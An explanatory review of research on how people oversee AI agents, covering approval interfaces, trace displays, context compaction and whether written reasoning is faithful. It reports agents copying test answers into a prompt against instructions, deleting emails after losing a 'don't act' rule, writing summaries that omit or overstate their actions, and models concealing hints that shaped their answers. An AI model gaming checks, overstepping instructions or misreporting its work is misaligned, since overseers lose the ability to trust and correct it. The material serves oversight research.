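Much of the protection seems to have come from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With people overseeing it, avoidance averaged 98% on those 11 and only 54% on the five it had asked about.

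| Manipulation on which the agent had stopped to ask | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Pressure to register an account | 40% | 25% |

People still did better on four of these five than they did alone. They often avoided a manipulation without identifying it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This caution is useful, but it leaves the task unfinished.

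Participants reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of responses when they supervised the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices, which left them less attention for the page. The recordings may have made people more passive than they would be with a live agent, because approval required no action.

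### Making people think before they approve

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents can weaken the skills that supervision requires, much as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. Samir Passi co-wrote their paper, the developer interview study and the laboratory fieldwork study, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

One objection is that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to use search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas supervising an agent means authorising its actions while keeping track of a changing plan. That explains why supervision is harder to learn, but doesn't show that people can't learn it. Participants in the coding experiment improved within a single session, although nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

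Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, making people reason before they approve. An interface could have them record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These steps, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, as checklists do in medicine.

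Two experiments offer some support for the idea. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they still sometimes did worse than they would have alone.

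People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and found them more difficult. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction would therefore probably reject the version that worked best. The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues studied a task closer to supervising agents. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. A second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

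Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to cognitive load, which suggests that a well-chosen question can force people to think without exhausting them. Asking both assumption and what-if questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. In separate sessions where 12 people tried both kinds, participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so preference was again a poor guide to what worked.

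Asking the expert about assumptions could have helped in the hospital example. Before allowing the deletion at step 32, the expert might have had to say what the deletion assumes about patients with no recorded weight. One answer is that these patients are spread evenly across the hospitals, which the expert could test by counting the rows for each hospital. In the coding experiment, such questions might have helped with the 29 misses in which nobody tested a particular requirement. They would probably have helped less with the five people who had the evidence but misread it.

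Neither experiment tested what happens when people answer similar questions every day for months. A reviewer who has typed "the data are representative" 50 times may type it the next time without looking at the data.

### Knowing when to look closer

Spending one minute on such a question at each of the 480 steps would take the expert eight hours, as long as the run itself. Dissanayake and colleagues write that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation", and Passi and Singh make the same argument. On this view, people should check lightly most of the time and recognise when a light check isn't enough.

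The choice can be put in terms of expected cost. Suppose p is the probability that a stage of the run contains a silent defect, g is how much a closer review raises the chance of catching it, and L is the cost of letting it through, in hours of work. A closer review that takes t hours is worthwhile when

p × g × L > t.

If one cleaning stage in ten contains a defect, and 20 minutes of closer review raises the chance of catching it from 40% to 70%, the review is worthwhile when missing a defect would be worse than losing about 11 hours of work. Publishing a study that wrongly claims to cover three hospitals would be far worse than that.

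The hard part is estimating p. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low or when the AI had done well so far. Low stakes are a good reason to check less, because L is small. A record of success is a weaker reason, because it shows only that people have noticed few errors, and an agent that often introduces silent defects can have the same record.

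Confidence doesn't help either, so something in the work itself has to prompt the reviewer to look closer. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces could show what a passing check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested, though they haven't tried this. In the hospital run, such an interface would show the reviewer that no check had compared the number of patients from each hospital before and after cleaning.

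## How should an agent's actions be shown to a reviewer?

An interface could show the number of patients per hospital on one line, but someone has to decide in advance to include it. Most tools show the agent's steps instead, because that works for any task. But a list of every step is too long to read, and a summary short enough to read can leave out the faulty step.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much agents' own summaries leave out by comparing coding agents' closing messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from developers' real work. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. At that rate, a summary of the hospital run would mention about 44 of its 480 steps. The study counted each statement as at most one action, so "I updated the tests" counts once even if the agent edited ten files.

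Summaries are meant to leave things out, so the low figure isn't a fault in itself. The bigger concern is that the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a thin summary doesn't warn a reviewer of trouble. The reports also increasingly reflected the agent's original plan as the work departed from it. A reviewer who reads only the report may therefore be worst informed about the runs that strayed furthest from the plan.

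*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries and preferred displays based on actions they could observe.

### Magentic-UI's display

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its display combines elements that many other tools use. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI*, the agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. During the run, the left half of the screen describes the agent's actions in text, and the right half shows the browser live. Each step of the plan has a banner, the agent's actions are listed under it, and a progress bar shows how many steps are finished.

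When the agent completes a plan step, the actions for that step collapse under a banner to keep the screen from filling up. After the agent gives its final answer, the user can reopen the banners or ask follow-up questions. Icons beside the actions open screenshots from those points in the run.

In the hospital run, a banner labelled "Clean the data" would collapse within the first hour and hide the deletion at step 32. To find the error, the expert would have to reopen a step marked complete. Unlike a failed step, which is easy to notice, an error that doesn't make its step fail usually ends up hidden under a collapsed banner.

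### Errors that people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this display and several alternatives in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of the same large technology company. Several of the researchers had helped build Magentic-UI, which makes their unflattering results more believable.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent or try again. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

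| Task | Wrong results | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the basket held only two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent saw the heading of the appetizer section but didn't scroll down |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

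The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, where residents pay a different price. One found out because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. The study can't separate poor reviewing from the agent's inability to correct itself, but it shows that people can accept a made-up price even when the whole trace is available to them.

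### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked participants to judge answers the agent had already produced. The original trace stayed available beside each display.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short explanation of the answer, with links from its claims to highlighted screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about museum membership, a requirement might be the number of children, and an assumption might be that the family brings no guests.

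| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

Users did best with the specification display, but it isn't clear how much the design contributed. Each display had its own three tasks, so those for the specification display may have been easier to judge. Its users also spent over two minutes longer on each task and opened the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of them felt lost without the order of events, which may have helped by leading them to check the trace.

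On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least of the four displays, but thought it would help them most in checking an answer. Nobody ranked the flowchart first for checking.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another was satisfied because the agent had visited the right website and opened its staff directory.

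Comparing the agent's approach with one's own is a good way to catch a bad plan, but it doesn't help when the plan is good and the agent carries out one step badly. A flowchart of the hospital run would show "clean data", "fit model" and "write report", the same three stages an expert would have chosen, whether the agent had deleted 11,000 patients from the data or none.

How much a sensible process should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong runs look sensible too. By Bayes' rule,

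odds that the answer is right, after the review = odds before × P(looks reasonable | right) / P(looks reasonable | wrong).

Suppose a reviewer expects 80% of an agent's answers to be right, and that 95% of right runs and 85% of wrong runs look reasonable. Seeing a reasonable-looking run should raise the reviewer's estimate that the answer is right from 80% to only 82%. People probably give it far more weight, because a coherent story is easy to follow and gives them no reason to doubt it.

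Screenshots can reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display offered evidence for every claim they could think of, even though they hadn't opened all of it. One participant pointed out that citations lead the reader to check the sources the agent used and not think about others.

The agent's process still matters. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent got an acceptable answer about fruit flies by using one fly to represent the whole group. That answer would have met a list of requirements for the answer alone, so the list also needs requirements for the method, such as "average each fly before averaging the group".

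### Requirements linked to evidence

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshot.

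Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Values around 0.2 count as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

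| Measure | Ordinary trace | Linked requirements | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time on wrong answers that people caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in all judgements, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence in wrong answers that people accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
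| Confidence in right answers that people accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% is two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper's breakdown implies that both came from accepting right answers, since participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

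People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface. The interval for that difference includes zero, so even the gain in speed is uncertain.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. Sending low-confidence judgements to a second reviewer could therefore have caught some of the missed errors with the ordinary trace, but probably not with the new interface. These confidence results are based on 11 missed errors per interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

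The researchers think that web access may have made the results more similar, because many participants did the task themselves. Reviewers of agents would seldom do that in practice. They would also see errors in fewer than half of the answers, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the 13 out of 24 caught here.

### What a green tick means

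Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test a version without them. One participant said of the ticks, "It just seems like it's 100% confident."

The researchers placed the ticks by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. This was a fair imitation of a real system, but a reader would naturally take a tick to mean that the agent had met the requirement, when it meant only that the agent reported doing so.

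A separate model could check the agent's claims before the interface shows a tick, but it may approve too many unsupported ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then had 99 of its verdicts checked by hand. The model approved 29 of the 36 claims that the human coder found supported (81%), but also 37 of the 63 that the coder found unsupported (59%). After seeing this result, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. By the formula above, a tick from such a checker should raise a reviewer's estimate from 80% to only about 85%. A stronger checker with easier claims should do better, since this model was small and simple matching rules couldn't settle the claims it judged.

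A safer display would show the result of each step instead of a tick. "Hospitals in the cleaned table: A, B" takes no longer to read than "Data cleaned ✓", and an expert who knows there should be three hospitals can see that one is missing. The interface must take the hospital names from the table itself, because the agent may report them incorrectly.

### Finding facts and finding errors

AgentGUI, the interface from the trial described earlier, shows the same run at four levels of detail. An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results. An overview shows how long each part of the work took, a console shows the commands and their output, and a debugging view lists every call to the model.

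Zhao and colleagues compared it with a dashboard that contained the same kinds of information, so the 55-second difference per question came mainly from how the information was arranged. Participants saved the most time on questions about which files the agent had produced (74 seconds) and how it had spent its time (59 seconds).

These results are weak evidence of whether people would notice a mistake, because the researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions about each run and told participants where to look for the answers. The expert reviewing the hospital run has to think of the questions, such as how many rows the agent deleted at step 32. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the defects people missed came from requirements they never thought to test.

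One run in the AgentGUI trial contained a real violation. The agent was supposed to improve a prompt for answering medical questions, but it copied answers from the practice set into the prompt, which its instructions prohibited. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test questions. Researchers could learn more about oversight by giving people such a run without asking them questions about it and seeing who reports the copying.

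AgentGUI can also have a second model audit a run. The auditor turns the task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested this by running each of four small models 50 times on a task that required 15 files summarising a synthetic patient's records. After one audit, the completion rate rose from 10% to 26% for the smallest model, from 54% to 70% and from 44% to 78% for the two mid-sized models, and from 92% to 98% for the largest.

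The scoring program checked only that the 15 files existed, so an agent could have filled them all with wrong numbers and scored 100%. The experiment also didn't compare the audit with asking the agent to try again. The result supports using a model to find missing files, which would leave the human reviewer more time to judge what the files contain.

### Graphs and timelines

Other tools display the trace differently. Zhao and colleagues mention IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer, which displays trajectories and collects people's feedback on them, and Agentflow, which draws a live coding session as a branching graph. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in simulated apps, comes with a timeline of the agent's thoughts, actions and tool results. Developers can edit an earlier event and replay the run from there. A timeline shows when each event happened, but a harmless file search can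 take up as much space as the deletion of 11,000 patient records.

Graphs can make patterns in an agent's actions easier to see. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) colours each action by its purpose, such as locating a fault, changing the code or testing the change. It merges repeated actions into one node, so an agent that keeps returning to the same actions produces a visible loop. Across 3,973 runs, the logs averaged 35,664 lines and the graphs about 35 nodes. Clicking on a node opens the original steps.

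Five people searched the graphs for runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They answered 21 of 25 questions correctly with the graphs and 2 of 25 with a text viewer. However, everyone used the graphs second, after practising on the same kinds of question, and the tasks suited a visual search. No task involved judging whether the agent had made a mistake. *TraceView* (2026), which displays attempts to repair programs as labelled graphs, reports design feedback from five researchers but no test of accuracy.

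Yan and colleagues report a more encouraging result for VibeTrace, the system they designed after their interviews. It displays a coding run as a map of connected steps that users can open. In their user studies, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with ordinary logs. When people already know that something went wrong, diagnosing it is easier than noticing a silent defect. The map can help a developer trace a crash to its cause, but there was no crash at step 32.

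### Showing what the agent did not do

Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know which alternatives the agent had not chosen and what it had failed to find. A trace is a poor source for this because it records only what happened.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a finished research run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, with a reason for each rejection. The runs in the study lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 22 postponed options and six rejected ones.

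Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. Their median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Their median workload score, on a 20-point scale, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. The ordinary log included the same rejected and postponed options as Atlas, but participants often couldn't find them. The study notes that these results are self-reported and don't establish that anyone checked the work more accurately.

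Six of the participants used Atlas for a week in their own work, and one case was promising. A participant had thought from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

The tree can include only alternatives that the agent wrote down. If the agent in the hospital run wrote that it had considered estimating the missing weights and decided against it, the expert would see a rejected branch at step 32. The expert would see no branch there if the agent deleted the rows without considering anything else.

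To show a gap of that kind, the interface needs a list of what should be there. It can then display

missing items = items on the list − items that the work covers.

The list can come from the user's instructions, the agent's input or the expert. In the hospital run, the input has three hospitals and the cleaned table has two, so comparing them would reveal the missing one. For the tuna recipes, the interface could list the sections of the website and mark those that the agent never opened. Information that the agent looked for and didn't find should have its own mark, like the yellow question mark in the third study's interface, so that the expert can tell an estimated price from one on the aquarium's website.

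### What to show first

The studies support showing the result and its requirements first, with the steps one click away. This layout would do that for the hospital run.

| When the reviewer sees it | What it contains | In the hospital run |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The result and its requirements, with unmet and untested ones at the top | "Must cover all three hospitals: not tested" |
| Directly below | Assumptions that could change the result, and options the agent rejected | "Assumes that patients without a recorded weight resemble the others" |
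| After one click | The action behind a claim, with its output and the data before and after | The deletion command, with 40,000 rows before and 29,000 after |
| On request | The full trace, with search, a timeline and the raw log | All 480 steps |

Nobody has tested this exact layout. The main evidence for putting requirements first is the second Microsoft study, whose tasks differed between displays. The third study suggests that a reviewer may become more confident without catching more errors. Putting untested requirements at the top might reduce that risk, because the reviewer would see unfinished work before any reassurance. One participant in the second study suggested highlighting unverified requirements to make them easier to spot.

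A list of requirements can also mislead by being incomplete. If the agent writes the list and leaves out "must cover all three hospitals", every item can be correct while the result is wrong. Two participants in the third study grew suspicious when an answer listed few or no assumptions, since the agent must have made some. The expert should be able to add requirements, preferably while the agent is still planning. The agent should also ask about especially important assumptions during the run. Participants in the first study wanted more such questions, although the researchers expect asking about every decision to overburden people.

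Extra views can also make an interface harder to use. Participants in the third study complained about the number of parts they had to learn, and three of the 14 people in the Atlas study found it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary chat window. During the week of free use, most people stayed in the chat and didn't discover the other views on their own. If the missing hospital appears only in a view that the expert has to look for, many experts will never see it.

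## How can a reviewer see what the agent knows and what it has changed?

A list of requirements can show the expert that Hospital C is missing, but not why the agent dropped it or what else the agent changed. The expert needs to see what was in the agent context when the agent acted to find the cause, and the environment state to repair the damage. A list of the agent's actions doesn't reliably show either.

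### How the harness builds the input

A model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the earlier history again at every step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this:

1. The input opens with a system message, a list of available tools and general instructions for the model.
2. The harness adds permission rules, such as which folders the agent may write to, then any standing instructions from the user's files and a note of the current folder.
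3. The user's request comes next.
4. The model replies with a final message or asks for a tool, for example to run a command.
5. If the model asks for a tool, the harness runs it, appends the model's reasoning, the request and the result to the input, and calls the model again.

If permissions change during a run, Codex appends the new rules to the input and leaves the old ones in place, so a reviewer who searches for "permissions" may find a rule that no longer applies.

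Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The session begins with a system prompt that the user never sees. The harness then loads notes saved from earlier sessions and a file of project instructions into the context. It adds some rules only when the agent opens a file they apply to.

An agent can also delegate reading to a subagent, a second agent with its own separate context. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If a subagent had cleaned the hospital table and reported "removed incomplete rows", the main agent would have only that summary in its context, not the deletion itself, and would know no more than an expert who read the same summary.

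### What compaction removes

The mildest form of compaction deletes old tool results but keeps a record of the calls. More often, a model writes a summary that replaces the conversation.

Few users know the details that determine what an agent retains after compaction. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then reloads the main project instructions and re-reads up to five recently modified files. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its location. Rules tied to particular files are summarized with the rest of the conversation, so whether the agent still has a rule after compaction can depend on which file contains it.

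Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often summaries leave out rules an agent was given. Their agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't wrap the original in new code. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth left out 1.93. The models varied widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51.

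The first summary kept 69% of the rules, and 36% remained after ten summaries. If every summary had kept each rule with the same independent probability, only about 3% would have remained after ten. Rules that survive the first summary therefore seem more likely to survive later ones, although the mix of models also changes during the runs.

The researchers also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary of the conversation dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by re-reading its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. Two models with long inputs compacted often enough to judge, and their task scores hardly changed with the frequency of compaction, so good scores don't show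 that the summaries kept such instructions.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of instructions on average, compared with 81% in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues examined. Wang's group mostly used smaller open models and inserted artificial instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, often made by joining separate ones. The 81% is probably a better guide to current coding tools, but even at that rate a single compaction loses about one instruction in five.

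Losing a rule during compaction can change what an agent does. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

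Salle and colleagues could not show the same effect in their runs because the agents began to break the rules before the first compaction. A missing rule is therefore one possible explanation for a violation, but the reviewer still has to check whether it is the right one.

### An error with no visible cause

Suppose the expert's opening request in the hospital run also tells the agent not to train the model on admissions from 2025, because the health service needs them for a final test. The harness summarises that request along with everything else.

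| Step | What the trace shows | What the agent's input contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expert's instruction about 2025 | The instruction |
| 3 | The agent plans to set the 2025 admissions aside | The instruction and the plan |
| 190 | "Context compacted" | "Cleaned table ready, 2021 to 2025. Next: fit and compare models." |
| 260 | The agent trains on all five years | The summary and recent steps, with no rule about 2025 |
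| 410 | The agent tests the model on 2025 and reports high accuracy | The same gap |

The test result looks better than it should because the model has already seen the admissions it is being tested on. An expert reading the trace sees the agent accept the rule and then break it for no apparent reason. The expert would naturally respond with "follow the instructions you were given", but the agent no longer has those instructions by step 260.

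A reviewer who could open the agent's input at step 260 would write a different correction. They would restore the rule, put it somewhere that compaction doesn't touch, and have the agent retrain the model without the 2025 data. They would also mark the summary at step 190 as the faulty step, because the agent's choice at step 260 was reasonable given its input.

### Opening the context to the reviewer

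An interface could let the expert select any step and see the input the model received, with the source and fate of each item. At step 260 it might put the losses first:

| Item | Source | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not train on 2025 admissions" | Expert, step 1 | Dropped at step 190 |
| Notes on how each hospital records weight | File opened at step 12 | Only the file's location remains |
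| "Predict readmission within 30 days" | Expert, step 1 | Shortened at step 190 |
| Folders the agent may write to | Harness | Unchanged |

Much of this takes little storage to record. Between compactions, each new input in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a harness needs to save only the additions, plus a full copy of the input before and after each compaction.

Comparing the two copies is harder. A word-by-word comparison of 100,000 tokens with a one-page summary would mark nearly everything as deleted. The expert needs to compare instructions, decisions and open questions instead. A model would have to extract these, and models make mistakes here too. When Salle and colleagues used a second model to judge the real sessions, the measured share of dropped instructions rose from 19% to 24.5%.

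Some products also hide the result of compaction. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI also tells developers to treat its encrypted summaries as opaque. With such a service, the interface can show the input and any ordinary messages returned, but the expert can't check whether the encrypted item contains the rule about 2025.

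Keeping important instructions outside the summary avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any lasting instructions into a separate list, and append that list after each compaction. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the instructions. Agents then chose the action that followed the instruction in 93% to 96% of two-option test questions, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing.

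The same list could serve as memory that the expert can edit. The expert could read it in a minute, add the rule about 2025 if the model had missed it, and remove any rule that no longer applied. A wrong entry would do more harm than an ordinary mistake, because the harness would repeat it after every compaction. Wang and colleagues tested the list only on models, so it isn't known whether people would keep it accurate.

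Claude Code already has some of these controls. Users can see how much of the context each category takes up and which memory files Claude Code loaded. They can also edit those files and specify what a summary should keep. But the size of a category doesn't show whether a particular rule is still in the context.

### Which item influenced the action?

Even with the full input on screen, the expert may not know which of several hundred items led to an action. One way to estimate this is to remove an item and see whether the action becomes less likely. For an action a and a context C, the influence of item i is

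log P(a | C) − log P(a | C without i).

A large positive value means the item made the action more likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) reduces the computation needed by removing random groups of items and fitting a simple model that predicts how the probability of the answer changes. In tests on summaries and question answering, a few dozen removals were often enough to find the passages that mattered most.

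For an agent with 100,000 tokens of context, 32 removals require processing up to 3.2 million tokens to explain one action. An expert could do this for step 260 but not for all 480 steps. The method also misses errors that appear in more than one place. If two files contain the same wrong figure, removing either one changes little, so both look harmless.

A more serious limitation for long runs is that the method can score only items that are present. At step 260, it might show that the words "2021 to 2025" in the summary made the agent more likely to use every year. It couldn't detect the missing rule, so the reviewer would have to add the rule back and run the step again.

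In a rerun of the email experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction and kept the summary and mailbox the same. The agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. The missing instruction had therefore made deletions more likely, but the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was present.

A single rerun would have shown almost nothing. The agent left the emails alone 70% of the time without the instruction and 87% of the time with it, so one harmless rerun is only 1.24 times as likely if the instruction is present. A reviewer would need about 90 runs with the instruction and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The runs should use a copy of the environment so that they don't delete anyone's real email.

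### What the agent changed

The context also doesn't reliably record what happened outside the model. In the audit experiment with small models described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that one model often tried to save files in locations that the sandbox, a restricted workspace, didn't allow. These attempts failed, so some required files didn't exist until an audit found that they were missing. A reviewer who saw only the attempts could have counted those files as finished.

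Reviewers usually see code changes as a diff, a list of added and deleted lines. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used diffs to review finished work, but felt they had to reread everything after each fix because the agent might have changed something unrelated. An interface could reduce this work by showing changes since the person's last review as well as changes since the run began.

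A line-by-line diff of the hospital table would contain 11,000 deleted rows, too many for a reviewer to read. Row counts per hospital are quick to read, but the grouping has to suit the task. The same deletion might look like an even loss across the table if the rows were grouped by year or sex. A reasonable default is to group by each column that has few distinct values and put the most uneven losses at the top.

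For a live database, the interface needs a log of each insertion, update and deletion, as well as the net difference between the start and end of the run. If the agent deletes the appointments table and restores it ten minutes later, the net difference shows no change, even though patients couldn't book in between. The log also needs to include the account that made each change, because other people may also be changing the database.

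Screenshots are useful when the result is visual, such as a web form or a chart. They are weak evidence about data, because a screenshot of a table's first 20 rows could look the same before and after Hospital C's data disappeared from the table.

A checkpoint is a saved copy that lets the expert return to an earlier point. It should include the agent's context as well as the files. If the expert restores only the table from before step 32, the agent's input will still contain the message that cleaning is complete, and the agent may continue as if the rows were gone. AgentGUI saves and restores the trajectory and the workspace together.

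Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. Bolin also notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own command tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An interface should mark actions that restoring the files won't undo, preferably before the agent takes them.

A program can check the agent's claims about counts, files and dates against the same records, but it can't easily check whether deleting the rows was medically reasonable.

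### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Showing all of this at once would overwhelm the expert again. Mica Endsley, whose experiment with failing automation was described earlier, provides a way to sort it. In 1995 she divided situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

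| Level | The expert's question | Useful display | In the hospital run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is there now? | Changes to the data, current instructions, failed actions | Hospital C has 0 rows |
| Understanding | Why did it happen, and does it matter? | The input at the chosen step, the source of each item, requirements beside the results | The rule about 2025 disappeared at step 190 |
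| Projection | What will happen if nobody acts? | Planned actions, results that depend on a faulty file, space left before the next compaction | The agent is about to send the report |

Facts should come first, because people can't interpret what they haven't noticed. Debra Jones and Endsley (1996) classified lapses of situation awareness in aviation incident reports and found that about three quarters were failures to perceive the information. Aviation reports differ from agent traces, but an expert who doesn't know that a hospital has disappeared has no reason to open the input at step 32.

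Current tools probably support projection the least, since traces and diffs describe the past. A simple improvement would be to warn the expert before compaction. An expert who sees at step 185 that the harness is about to summarise the opening instructions can protect the rule about 2025 in a few seconds, whereas finding the consequences at step 410 would mean repeating more than 200 steps.

### Can the agent's written reasoning explain its actions?

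Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Reading it may be the quickest way to learn why they did something, but only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the action. Unfaithful reasoning can still be convincing, as when a person gives a sensible reason for a choice they made out of habit.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

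If an agent's reasoning mentions only a quarter of the hints that influence it, finding no mention of a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no influence. A reviewer who thought there was a 20% chance that the hint influenced the agent should lower that estimate only to about 16%.

Other results are more encouraging. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating while it trained on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI (2025), tested a wider range of models and tasks. It also found that monitoring worked better with access to the reasoning, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

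The kind of task may explain much of the difference. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, but it may need to write down intermediate steps to solve a long programming problem. Written reasoning therefore probably reveals more about a complicated plan than about a small bias or an unstated assumption. The deletion at step 32 took one ordinary command, so the agent had little need to write anything about Hospital C.

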